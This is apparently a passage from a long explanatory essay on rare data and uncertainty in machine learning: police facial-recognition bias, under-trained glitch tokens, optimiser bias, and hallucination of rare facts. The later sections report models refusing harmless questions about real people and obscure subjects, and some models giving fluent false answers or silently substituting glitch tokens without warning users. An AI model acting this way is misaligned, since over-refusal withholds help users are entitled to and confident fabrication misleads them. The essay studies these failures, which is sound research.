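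A false positive in a police search affects the person in the gallery whom the software wrongly suggests, not the unknown person in the probe. Step 5 therefore depends on whom the police search for as well as how the software performs. NPL calculated which groups the top false candidates would come from at a threshold of 0.7. If police searched equally often for each of the six groups, 37% would be Black women and 4% would be white men. If searches were proportional to arrests, the shares would be 9% and 29%.

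The second result does not show that the software is fair. White men accounted for 69% of those arrests, Black women for about 1%, and Asian men for 7%, but Asian men made up 27% of the false candidates. NPL's calculation also used a balanced gallery, and the real database may not be balanced.

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test, police search some 19 million photographs about 25,000 times a month. That gallery is about 100 times larger than NPL's, so a search at any given threshold has many more chances to produce a false positive. A trained user and an investigating officer must review the candidates, and the Home Office says no decision is based on the software alone. NPL did not test how many errors this review catches.

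Police in the UK disagreed about which threshold to use. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned potential matches had fallen from 56% to 14%. This drop doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because the missing matches include false ones. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the hit rate by only about seven points, but images from security cameras are often worse than the photographs in that test.

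The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In NPL's test, a hit rate that high required a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, and at those thresholds the differences between groups were large.

The Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. NPL tested it with similar methods, and according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, some settings give high accuracy with no significant demographic variation. This suggests that large gaps are not inevitable. However, a test with a few hundred people can miss small differences, and the results do not show whether the improvement came from more varied training data or something else.

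Wilding and Boffey found that British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026. In one, police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A single false match is not enough to determine whether a shortage of training photographs caused it. The footage could have prevented the arrest despite the false match. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes a similar failure in Florida, where police treated search candidates as sufficient grounds for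 arrest instead of investigating them independently.

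## Rare words and under-trained tokens in language models

Rare words, the second of AWS's two examples, are easier to study than faces in that anyone with the training text can count how often each word appears. But a language model processes tokens instead of words, and a rare word may consist of tokens that appear millions of times.

### From words to tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters or bytes, joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size, such as 50,000 or 250,000 tokens. It might first form "lo", then "low", then "lower" from a text full of "low", "lower" and "lowest". The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same joins in the same order.

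Tokenizers usually keep common words as single tokens and split rare words into several. "Lowermost" might become "lower" and "most", for example, so a rare word can be made of common tokens. Rare tokens can arise when engineers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, because a string that is common in the first may hardly appear in the second.

Zipf's law describes how unevenly words and tokens occur. In its simplest form, a token's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common token appears a tenth as often as the most common one. In a vocabulary of 100,000, the token of rank r then makes up this share of the text:

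(1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000) ≈ 1/(12.09 × r)

The most common token makes up 8.3% of the text, while the rarest appears about 830 times in a billion tokens. The rarer half of the vocabulary accounts for less than 6% of the text.

The rarest tokens in real vocabularies appear less often than Zipf's law predicts. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) used the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models to split English Wikipedia text into about 120 million tokens. Zipf's law predicts about 76 occurrences for the rarest of the tokenizer's 128,256 tokens, but only 65,569 of them appeared at all, and the rarest tenth of those appeared once or twice each. One likely reason is that the vocabulary also covers other languages. Many training runs use hundreds of billions of tokens, so rare tokens can appear more often in them than in this sample.

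### How training changes a rare token

A language model stores two lists of numbers for each token. The first is the input embedding, which represents the token when it appears in the text that the model is processing. The second is the output vector, which the model uses to predict whether the token comes next. The model condenses the text so far into a vector h, and token i, with output vector w_i, gets the score z_i = w_i · h. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the probability of token i is

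p_i = e^(z_i) / [e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_V)]

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its gradient with respect to the score z_i is

p_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 if token i came next and 0 if it did not. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the output vector by −η(p_i − y_i)h. Whenever another token is the right answer, w_i moves away from h by the small amount ηp_i h. When token i is the right answer, w_i moves towards h by the much larger amount η(1 − p_i)h.

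Suppose a token comes next once in a million times and the model always gives it a probability of one in a million. If we ignore differences between contexts, the 999,999 small training updates that lower the token's probability cancel the single large update that raises it, so the average probability settles at the token's true frequency.

The input embedding gets no such steady stream of corrections. Its gradient is exactly zero whenever the token is absent from the batch, the set of passages that the model processes in one training step. (Some models use the same numbers for both purposes, and their input embeddings do move at every step.)

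This difference matters for step 2 of the chain. All of the training text provides evidence about a token's frequency, and 830 occurrences in a billion are enough to estimate it to within about 3.5%. The evidence about the token's meaning comes only from the passages around those 830 occurrences, so a rare token's meaning remains much more uncertain than its frequency.

Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that a token seen once in their Wikipedia text receives at most a hundred-thousandth of the gradient signal of a very common token, where signal is the sum of the input embedding's squared gradients over training. The estimate is rough because it treats each occurrence of the common token as a separate update. Such a token appears about 136 times in a batch of 16,384 tokens but gets a single combined update. With one update per batch, the upper limit from the same inequality rises to about one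 seven-hundredth. The true ratio could still be smaller, since 136 occurrences can produce a larger gradient than one.

The ratio is also a poor guide to whether the model has enough examples of a rare token. A token that appears once in 120 million tokens would appear about 1,660 times in the 200 billion training tokens. That may be plenty to learn what a word means, even if a common token appears a million times as often.

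Their experiments suggest that ordinary training leaves something unlearned. They added eight lookup tables to a billion-parameter model to supply every layer with information about each token's identity. With the same amount of training text, the loss on the rarest tenth of tokens fell by 0.704, so the model gave them about twice the probability it did without the tables. For the most common tenth, the loss fell by 0.068, an increase in probability of about 7%. Some of the poor performance on rare tokens was therefore avoidable without more text. The tables also add parameters, so this may partly be the effect that Gu and colleagues found with biographies, where larger models learned facts that smaller ones left out.

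Rare tokens are also learned later. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in test passages while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a short period of training, then levelled off again. On average, the drop came substantially later for rare tokens than for common ones. It also came later for tokens that the model could predict only from a long stretch of preceding text.

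Language models seem to develop neurons specialized for rare tokens during training. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) found that 1.7% of the last-layer neurons in a model with 410 million parameters had an outsized effect on the loss for rare tokens. Some of these neurons raised the tokens' probability and others lowered it. No such group stood out early in training.

### Rare words as input and as output

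Suppose one in 50,000 texts that begin "The zookeeper fed the" continues with "okapi". A model that gives "okapi" a probability of 0.00002 is then correct. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 10.8 when "okapi" comes next, compared with 0.7 for a word with a probability of one half. The uncertainty is aleatoric, because training on more texts of the same kind would not help the model predict which animal the next zookeeper feeds.

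In "The closest living relative of the okapi is the", the rare word is part of the input. Almost any zoologist would continue with "giraffe", so there is little aleatoric uncertainty. A model that has hardly ever processed the word "okapi" may not find the answer, and more text about okapis would help. (Questions about rare facts, to which language models often invent answers, are of this kind.)

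A rare word in the input gives some reason to suspect that a model is ignorant, but a low probability for a rare word in the output is not by itself a sign of ignorance. In practice, how rare a word is has little to do with how rare the words before it are. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) compared the frequency of each token in Wikipedia text with the frequency of the one to five tokens before it, and found correlations between −0.12 and −0.01.

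Nishida and colleagues also tested whether looking up similar passages helps a model predict rare tokens. They combined GPT-2's predictions with those from a store of about 117 million tokens of text. Predictions improved overall, but for tokens that appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the probabilities from the store were lower than GPT-2's own. For most rare tokens, the retrieved passages did not contain the right answer, so additional text helps with a rare token only if the method can find the relevant part.

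### When a low probability is too low

Testing whether a model gives rare text too little probability requires knowing the text's true probability, which nobody knows for English. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by making an artificial language. They trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the sentences it generated as the language, so they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million generated sentences and tested them on 500,000 others.

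The new models gave the test sentences too little probability on average. This is true of every imperfect model, because the average of log p_model − log p_true over sentences drawn from the true language is zero for a perfect model and negative for any other. More informatively, the error was larger for rarer sentences. Length may explain part of this, because long sentences tend to be rare and offer more chances to go wrong. LeBrun and colleagues also found that some of the missing probability had gone to garbled versions of sentences.

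By about the fifth pass through the training data, one model's probability estimates for the training sentences were almost exactly right, even for rare sentences, but its estimates for new sentences stayed too low. Training on up to 30 million sentences reduced this error but did not eliminate it. The part of the error that more data removed was epistemic by definition. However, these results concern rare sentences, which can consist entirely of common words.

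For single rare tokens, the optimiser can itself cause a model to underestimate their probability. Most language models are trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by a running average of the size of recent gradients. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, explains how this upsets the balance between the large upward push when a rare token appears and the small downward pushes when it doesn't. The large gradient immediately raises the running average, so the optimiser shrinks the upward step. The average then decays during the long gap before the token's next appearance, so the optimiser divides the small downward steps by smaller and smaller numbers. The pushes no longer cancel at the token's true frequency, and the predicted probability settles below it.

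Kar derives the size of the shortfall for a simplified case, in which a token of frequency q appears at regular intervals and the optimiser is RMSProp, a relative of Adam. For long gaps between appearances, the ratio of the final probability to the true frequency is approximately

κ / [2(e^(κ/2) − 1)], with κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB)

B is the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ sets how slowly old values fade from the running average. The ratio is 0.77 when κ is 1 and 0.03 when κ is 10. The last token of the Zipf vocabulary has a q of 0.83 millionths, and β₂ is commonly set to 0.95. With these values and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ is about 15, and the model would give the token less than 0.5% of the probability it should have. With batches of four million tokens, the token would appear about three times in every batch, and the problem would hardly arise.

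Kar then trained a small language model on an artificial language of 2,048 tokens. Using Adam with β₂ at 0.95, the model typically assigned rare tokens an average probability of about one fifteenth of their frequency. Raising β₂ to 0.999 nearly removed the error. It is still unclear whether the error has a noticeable effect in large language models. Large batches should protect most tokens from it during initial training, but later training on a specialised collection often uses small batches.

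An ensemble would hardly reveal this underestimate, since members trained with the same optimiser and settings would share it.

### Under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training text, are the clearest cases of epistemic uncertainty about an input. The best-known example is the username "SolidGoldMagikarp". People also call these tokens glitch tokens because a model that receives one may produce garbled text or answer as if the user had written something else.

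Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these tokens from a model's weights. It uses the two learning mechanisms described above. The output vector of a token that never appears only ever moves away from h, and all unused tokens get similar pushes, so their output vectors end up pointing in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo take some tokens that are certain to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and average their output vectors to get a reference vector u. They then compute how far each token's output vector is from that direction:

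distance of token i = 1 − (w_i · u) / (|w_i| |u|)

A small distance suggests that the token is under-trained. In models that keep input and output vectors separate, an input embedding close to zero also suggests this. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so an embedding that gets no other updates ends up near zero.

To check these clues, Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious and prompted the model to repeat each one. With these prompts, the model is very likely to output a normal token next. Land and Bartolo counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. A low probability indicates a failure here because the token is the right answer.

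| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |
| Command R+ 104B | 255,029 | 75 / 5,012 | 0.03% |
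| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |

GPT-NeoX was trained on the same text as its tokenizer, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo uses essentially the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 178 tokens failed. GPT-J likewise uses GPT-2's tokenizer and has three times as many failures as GPT-2 XL. A mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's therefore seems to be a major cause of failure. Other causes also contribute, since the two Gemma models share a vocabulary but their failure counts differ fourfold.

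Byte-pair encoding also contributes, because it keeps the intermediate tokens it forms while building longer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "TheNitromeFan", another username, and the fragment "TheNitrome", which the tokenizer almost never produces once the longer token exists. A single document can also be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, to one file that repeats an enormous variable name to show how long such names can be.

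*From Where Words Come* (2026), a later study of code models, sorted under-trained tokens by type. Variable names and their parts make up 44% of these tokens in a smaller StarCoder2 model, while most of those in CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder are words or characters from non-Latin scripts. Tokenizer design can reduce the problem. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a tokenizer for Indian languages that fills the last tenth of its vocabulary with multi-word tokens instead of increasingly rare pieces of words. This tokenizer produced far fewer under-trained tokens than ordinary byte-pair encoding.

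Land and Bartolo's clues are good evidence for step 3 because they track missing data closely. OLMo's developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in the first pass through the training text, and the clues correlated strongly with these counts, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole vocabulary, 191 tokens failed, compared with 175 among the most suspicious 2%, so the clues picked out most of the failures.

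An ensemble might do worse, because its members could all agree about a token if weight decay has shrunk that token's embedding almost to zero in each of them. Land and Bartolo did not test this or measure epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. But they found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often replaced an under-trained token with something else, then failed to distinguish the two, and gave the user no warning in their answers.

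Step 4 holds for the confirmed tokens almost by construction, since each failed a test that normal tokens pass. It is less clear-cut with broader tests. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and labelled it a glitch token if the model failed at any of the three. In Llama 3.1 8B, 22,026 tokens failed, or 17% of the vocabulary, and in the much newer Qwen3.8 27B, 29,451 failed, or 12%. Most of these are probably not under-trained, because a token's embedding does not display its letters, so a model can fail to count the letters of a word it understands well. *GlitchPatch* also cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem has persisted through several generations of models.

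Their repair was to search for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string as each failing token, and to substitute it whenever the failing token came up. This fixed 85% of the failures on average across ten models and broke none of the tokens that had worked before. When asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, one model described a game about building forts. When a space in the middle split the string into two ordinary tokens, the model correctly described a library of icons.

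The model in that example had evidently learned about the icon library but could not access that knowledge through the under-trained token. A token can therefore be scarce in the training data even when information about the thing it names is not. Collecting more text about icon libraries would not address the cause of the failure.

### Words seen once

Tokenizers split most rare words into pieces, so under-trained tokens are a poor guide to how well models handle rare words. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested rare words directly in *LongTail-Swap*. They used small models trained on either 10 million or 100 million words of English, with eight model designs for each amount of text, and counted how often each noun and verb appeared in the training text.

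The part of the test on meaning uses pairs of equally rare words. A large language model wrote a correct sentence for each word, and swapping the words produced two wrong sentences. To illustrate with common words, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" becomes "The boat is sleeping on the mat". A small model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time. Two other parts test grammar in the same way, by swapping forms of one word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", or singular and plural.

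A rare word may be improbable as output even when it is used correctly. Comparing two sentences that both contain the word, only one of which uses it correctly, avoids this problem. The table shows the average drop in the models' accuracy, in percentage points, from words that appeared more than 512 times to the rarest ones. For the test of meaning, the rarest were words that had appeared once, and for the tests of grammar, they were forms that had never appeared.

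| Test | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Form of the word | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement (singular or plural) | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Average | 20.8 | 16.3 |

The drop is largest for meaning, as expected if a word's meaning depends on examples of that word and its grammar depends more on rules it shares with other words. It is good evidence for step 4. There is also some support for step 2, because models trained on the same text differed more from one another on rare words. In the test of meaning, the gap between the best and worst model was 1.4 times as large for the rarest words as for the most common ones after training on 10 million words, and 3.8 times as large after training on 100 million. However, the models had different designs, so they are not an ensemble in the usual sense.

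Even so, accuracy on words seen only once stayed well above chance. Algayres and colleagues suggest two explanations: a single weight update may be enough to learn something about a word, or the model may infer its meaning from its pieces. A reader who has never seen "unsinkability" can still guess what it means, and a model with tokens for "un", "sink" and "ability" has the same clues. Splitting words into pieces may also explain why rarity matters so little for agreement. If the tokenizer separates the plural "s" from the rest of a noun, the model can get agreement right without having learned the noun. Algayres and colleagues did not determine how much each of their two explanations contributes.

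The way they chose the test words also raises the scores. They kept a pair of words only if the large language model could pick the right sentences after reading one training sentence for each word, with the real word replaced by an invented one. This makes the test fair, since the training text always contains enough information to answer. But it leaves out words whose single appearance reveals nothing about their meaning, such as a noun in a bare list, and a model without helpful word pieces could only guess on those.

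Models trained on 100 million words did better on the rarest words than models trained on 10 million, even when the words had appeared equally often. They did so even though a word that appears four times in both texts makes up only a tenth as much of the larger one. This agrees with the formula of Rolf and colleagues, in which examples of other groups also reduce the error. A model that has learned more about the rest of English can learn more from each of the four sentences containing the word.

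Algayres and colleagues also tried supplying the missing knowledge without further training, by putting one sentence from the training text that contained the rare word in front of each test sentence. In the test of meaning, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average for words that had appeared fewer than eight times. For more common words, it lowered accuracy.

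## Rare facts and confident guesses in language models

A question made of common words can be about a fact that appears once or never in the training text. "In which month was the first head teacher of the village school born?" contains no rare word, but a model could only learn the answer from text about that one person. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Researchers call plausible but false statements like these hallucinations.

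A name, the thing it names and a particular fact about that thing can each be common or rare in a text. For example, "Farrokh Bulsara" is a rare name for a very famous singer, Freddie Mercury. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how the frequency of the name and the frequency of the thing relate to accuracy in Pythia-12B, a model with public training data. The model answered more accurately when either was common, but accuracy correlated more strongly with the frequency of the thing.

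Some facts about famous things are obscure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used 557 factual questions, many of them about the year in which a university, museum or bridge was founded. Models recalled the names of prominent institutions much better than those of obscure ones, but prominence helped only weakly with dates. This suggests that each fact needs enough mentions of its own. Similarly, *LMEnt* (2025) found that accuracy tracked the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer more closely than it tracked the subject's Wikipedia page views. For step 1 of the chain, then, the rarity of the fact itself matters most.

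### Estimating what a text leaves out

A simple method can estimate how often facts missing from a training text will come up, even though nobody can list them all. Alan Turing devised it, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 20 birds: nine sparrows, five pigeons, three robins, a wren, a kestrel and a heron. The last three are singletons, meaning species that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is the share of observations that are singletons, 3/20 or 15%.

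To see why this works, take one bird out of the record and check whether the other 19 include its species. They do for every sparrow, pigeon and robin, but not for the wren, the kestrel or the heron. So in three cases out of 20, the bird left out would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. In symbols, if species i has frequency p_i and there are n observations, the expected share of singletons is

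p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻¹ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ⁻¹ + …

with one term for each species. This is also exactly the expected chance that a bird seen after n − 1 others is new.

The estimate needs no assumption about how many species exist or how common they are. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites results showing that its typical error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the estimate is crude for 20 birds but very accurate for a billion sentences.

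### From singletons to false statements

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to argue that some language models must make false statements at a certain minimum rate. The argument concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not been trained further as assistants. It applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to one another. Birthdays are arbitrary because knowing a million of them doesn't help a model predict the next person's, whereas a model can learn to add and so work out sums it hasn't seen.

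Suppose the training text contains only true statements, and 20% of its statements about birthdays give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind would give birthdays that the training text lacks. A base model that imitates the text well should therefore give such birthdays in about 20% of its own birthday statements. But each missing birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the model has no evidence about which is right. Nearly all of these new statements will be false, so close to 20% of the model's birthday statements will be false.

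"Imitates well" here refers to a form of calibration. If all the statements that the model generates with a given probability together make up 5% of its output, they should also make up 5% of real text. This differs from the usual kind of calibration, which compares a model's confidence in its answers with how often they are right.

The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

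error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of singletons among N training examples, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. With 20% singletons, 364 wrong dates per person and no miscalibration, the minimum error rate is 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative number and so rules nothing out. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of roughly s, so nobody could raise the minimum much for large datasets.

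The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training text, called singletons, indicates how many others never appear in it. The model does not necessarily get the singletons wrong, since it may memorise a birthday from a single mention, as Feldman's theory of rare subpopulations requires.

The argument also does not explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that the titles of books and articles usually appear several times in a large training text, so there is no statistical reason for models to invent references. Models still invent them, perhaps because they lack the capacity to store every title. Gu and colleagues found a similar capacity limit when they trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies.

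This strongly supports steps 2 and 4 for arbitrary facts. The training text does not determine the missing answers, and a model that supplies them anyway is nearly always wrong. It helps less with step 3, because the share of singletons describes a whole body of text and does not measure the uncertainty of any single answer.

### Replies to the argument

A model can avoid the minimum error rate if it is not calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". It makes no errors, but its output looks nothing like ordinary text. Standard training pushes a base model towards calibration. The measure of miscalibration, δ, is the amount by which a small rescaling of the model's probabilities would change the training loss, so if δ were large, training could lower the loss by rescaling them.

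Later training can reduce hallucinations while making calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining hallucinations partly on how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones and that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. They show that any model that makes statements outside its training text will then, with high probability, make false ones, even if it gives up calibration. More training data does not solve the problem if the model still goes beyond that data.

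Assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this assumption would make discovery practically impossible, yet AI models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. They propose that the training data make some unseen statements plausible without establishing whether they are true. If half of these statements are true, a model that generates them would average one discovery for every false statement.

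Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries, meaning proposals that exactly matched results published after the models' original training data ended. A high share of singletons can therefore accompany correct new answers in a field with more structure, even though it is a warning sign for invented birthdays.

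Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link with hallucination directly by training simple models, which predict each item from the previous one, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the minimum rate because miscalibration also rose.

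In a second experiment, Miao and Kearns trained small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced hallucinations by about 40% in one model, T5-Small, when 27.65% of the facts were singletons. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots, repetition at the end increased hallucinations, and repetition at the start reduced them by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns think repetition makes a model more likely to generate facts it has learned well, which would reduce false statements without teaching the model any of the missing facts.

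### How accuracy changes with frequency

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues showed that language models answered questions about rare things less accurately, and this gap remains in recent models. Researchers usually concluded that the models had failed to store the rare facts, but that explanation now looks incomplete.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing name, date or place. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked plain questions in two wordings and two directions, such as where the band Oasis first played and which band first played at that club. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro. Rare facts come from the fifth of pages with the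 fewest views, and popular facts from the fifth with the most.

| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled at once, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled after reasoning, if stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The model had stored nearly all the rare facts but could recall under two thirds of them without first generating a chain of reasoning. Reasoning helped more with rare facts than with popular ones, although none of the questions needed several steps. Small models had stored far fewer of the rare facts.

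Step 2 does not apply to most of these facts, because the training data was enough to determine the answer and the model had stored it. More data might therefore not be necessary. The under-trained token for an icon library was a similar case.

However, even the least-read Wikipedia pages describe fairly prominent things, and page views are only a rough substitute for how often those things appear in the training text. The experiment does not show that models store facts that appeared once in an obituary or in the minutes of a council meeting.

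Popularity does not identify all errors either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the answers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by the page views of their subjects. The model's answers were correct 5% of the time for the least popular subjects and 52% of the time for the most popular. But one type of error rose with popularity, from 1% of answers to 14%. In these errors, the model's internal representation of the subject was about as strong as in correct answers. They made up more than a quarter of the errors about popular subjects, and a warning system that relied on rarity would miss them.

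### Whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy

A drop in accuracy on rare facts does less harm if the model's confidence drops too. Comparing rare and common facts is difficult because questions about obscure things may also be harder in other ways. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *COMPARISONQA* by asking the same multiple-choice question about two things of the same type, such as two universities. In each of the 283,455 pairs, one had many links to other entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and the other had few.

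Zong and colleagues tested 16 models, and all of them did worse on the rarer member of the pair. They also examined how uncertain OpenAI's models were. In the table, "common" and "rare" describe the subject of the question.

| Model and prompt | Errors, common | Errors, rare | Stated uncertainty, common | Stated uncertainty, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, question only | 14.4% | 26.2% | 13.5 | 18.3 |
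| GPT-4o-mini, with sample questions | 15.2% | 27.2% | 25.7 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with reasoning | 13.8% | 25.6% | 10.5 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 6.1% | 14.2% | 14.2 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o, with sample questions | 6.1% | 13.5% | 28.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 7.6% | 14.5% | 10.4 | 18.4 |

If we read stated uncertainty as the percentage chance of an error, GPT-4o-mini was well calibrated on common things when it received only the question, with a stated uncertainty of 13.5% and an error rate of 14.4%. It was overconfident on rare things, where its stated uncertainty was 18.3% and its error rate 26.2%. With reasoning, its error rate rose by almost 12 points from common to rare things, while its stated uncertainty rose by less than two. GPT-4o's stated uncertainty rose by more than its error rate with every prompt, and it was too cautious even about rare things.

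Whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy depends on the model and the prompt. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. For the open models, Zong and colleagues measured uncertainty by how improbable the text was under the model. This measure also rose for rare things, but a rare name can make text improbable even when the model can answer correctly.

Things that do not exist are a stricter test, since no training text can contain facts about them. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list all their knowledge of 100 invented things, including a "Valdora Strait" and an underground railway in Dresden, and to return an empty list for any unfamiliar subject. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of the 100, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. When it answered, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 45 false statements per subject.

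Models can also be too reluctant to answer. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 real people, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of them. They suspect that safety training taught it to withhold facts about people. If so, an empty list does not always indicate ignorance. Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty lists for 90 of 500 real subjects when set to reason only briefly, and for 15 when set to reason at length. With the extra reasoning, it listed 30.6% of the known facts, up from 17.2%, but it also guessed more, and the share of its statements that the reference texts supported fell from 85.3% to 76.9%.

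*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on knowledge that is rare in training text. It concludes that models asked about rare topics often give fluent, false answers instead of expressing uncertainty, and that later training can make models refuse harmless questions about obscure subjects.

The survey's rare topics include languages with little text online, such as Amharic and Sepedi; dialects of common languages, such as African American Vernacular English; and Indian languages written in Latin letters. Models rank holidays in the United States by popularity more accurately than those in sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia. They also do badly on rare diseases, local laws and the history of places whose records went online late. Some of these failures come from applying an ability unreliably rather than from missing facts. For example,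 models fail reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solve in standard English.

### Distinguishing ignorance from open questions

A model may be unsure because it does not know the right answer or because there are several right answers. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, contrast "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one obvious ending, with "Vänern is", which could continue in many ways.

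To tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, they used a larger model as a substitute for the true probabilities of English text. When a small model was uncertain about a token, they counted its uncertainty as epistemic if the large model was almost certain, since the answer was evidently knowable, and as aleatoric if the large model was just as uncertain.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the label from the small model's internal activations alone. Given one token of each kind, a probe trained on Wikipedia ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time, and more than 80% of the time on computer code. They compared only tokens on which the small model had similar entropy, so the probes must have used something other than the model's overall uncertainty.

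The method is weakest for rare facts. If a birthday appeared once in the training text, the large model may not have learned it either, and both models will be uncertain. The method then labels the date an open question, although looking it up would settle it. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in their large models' knowledge make some labels wrong.

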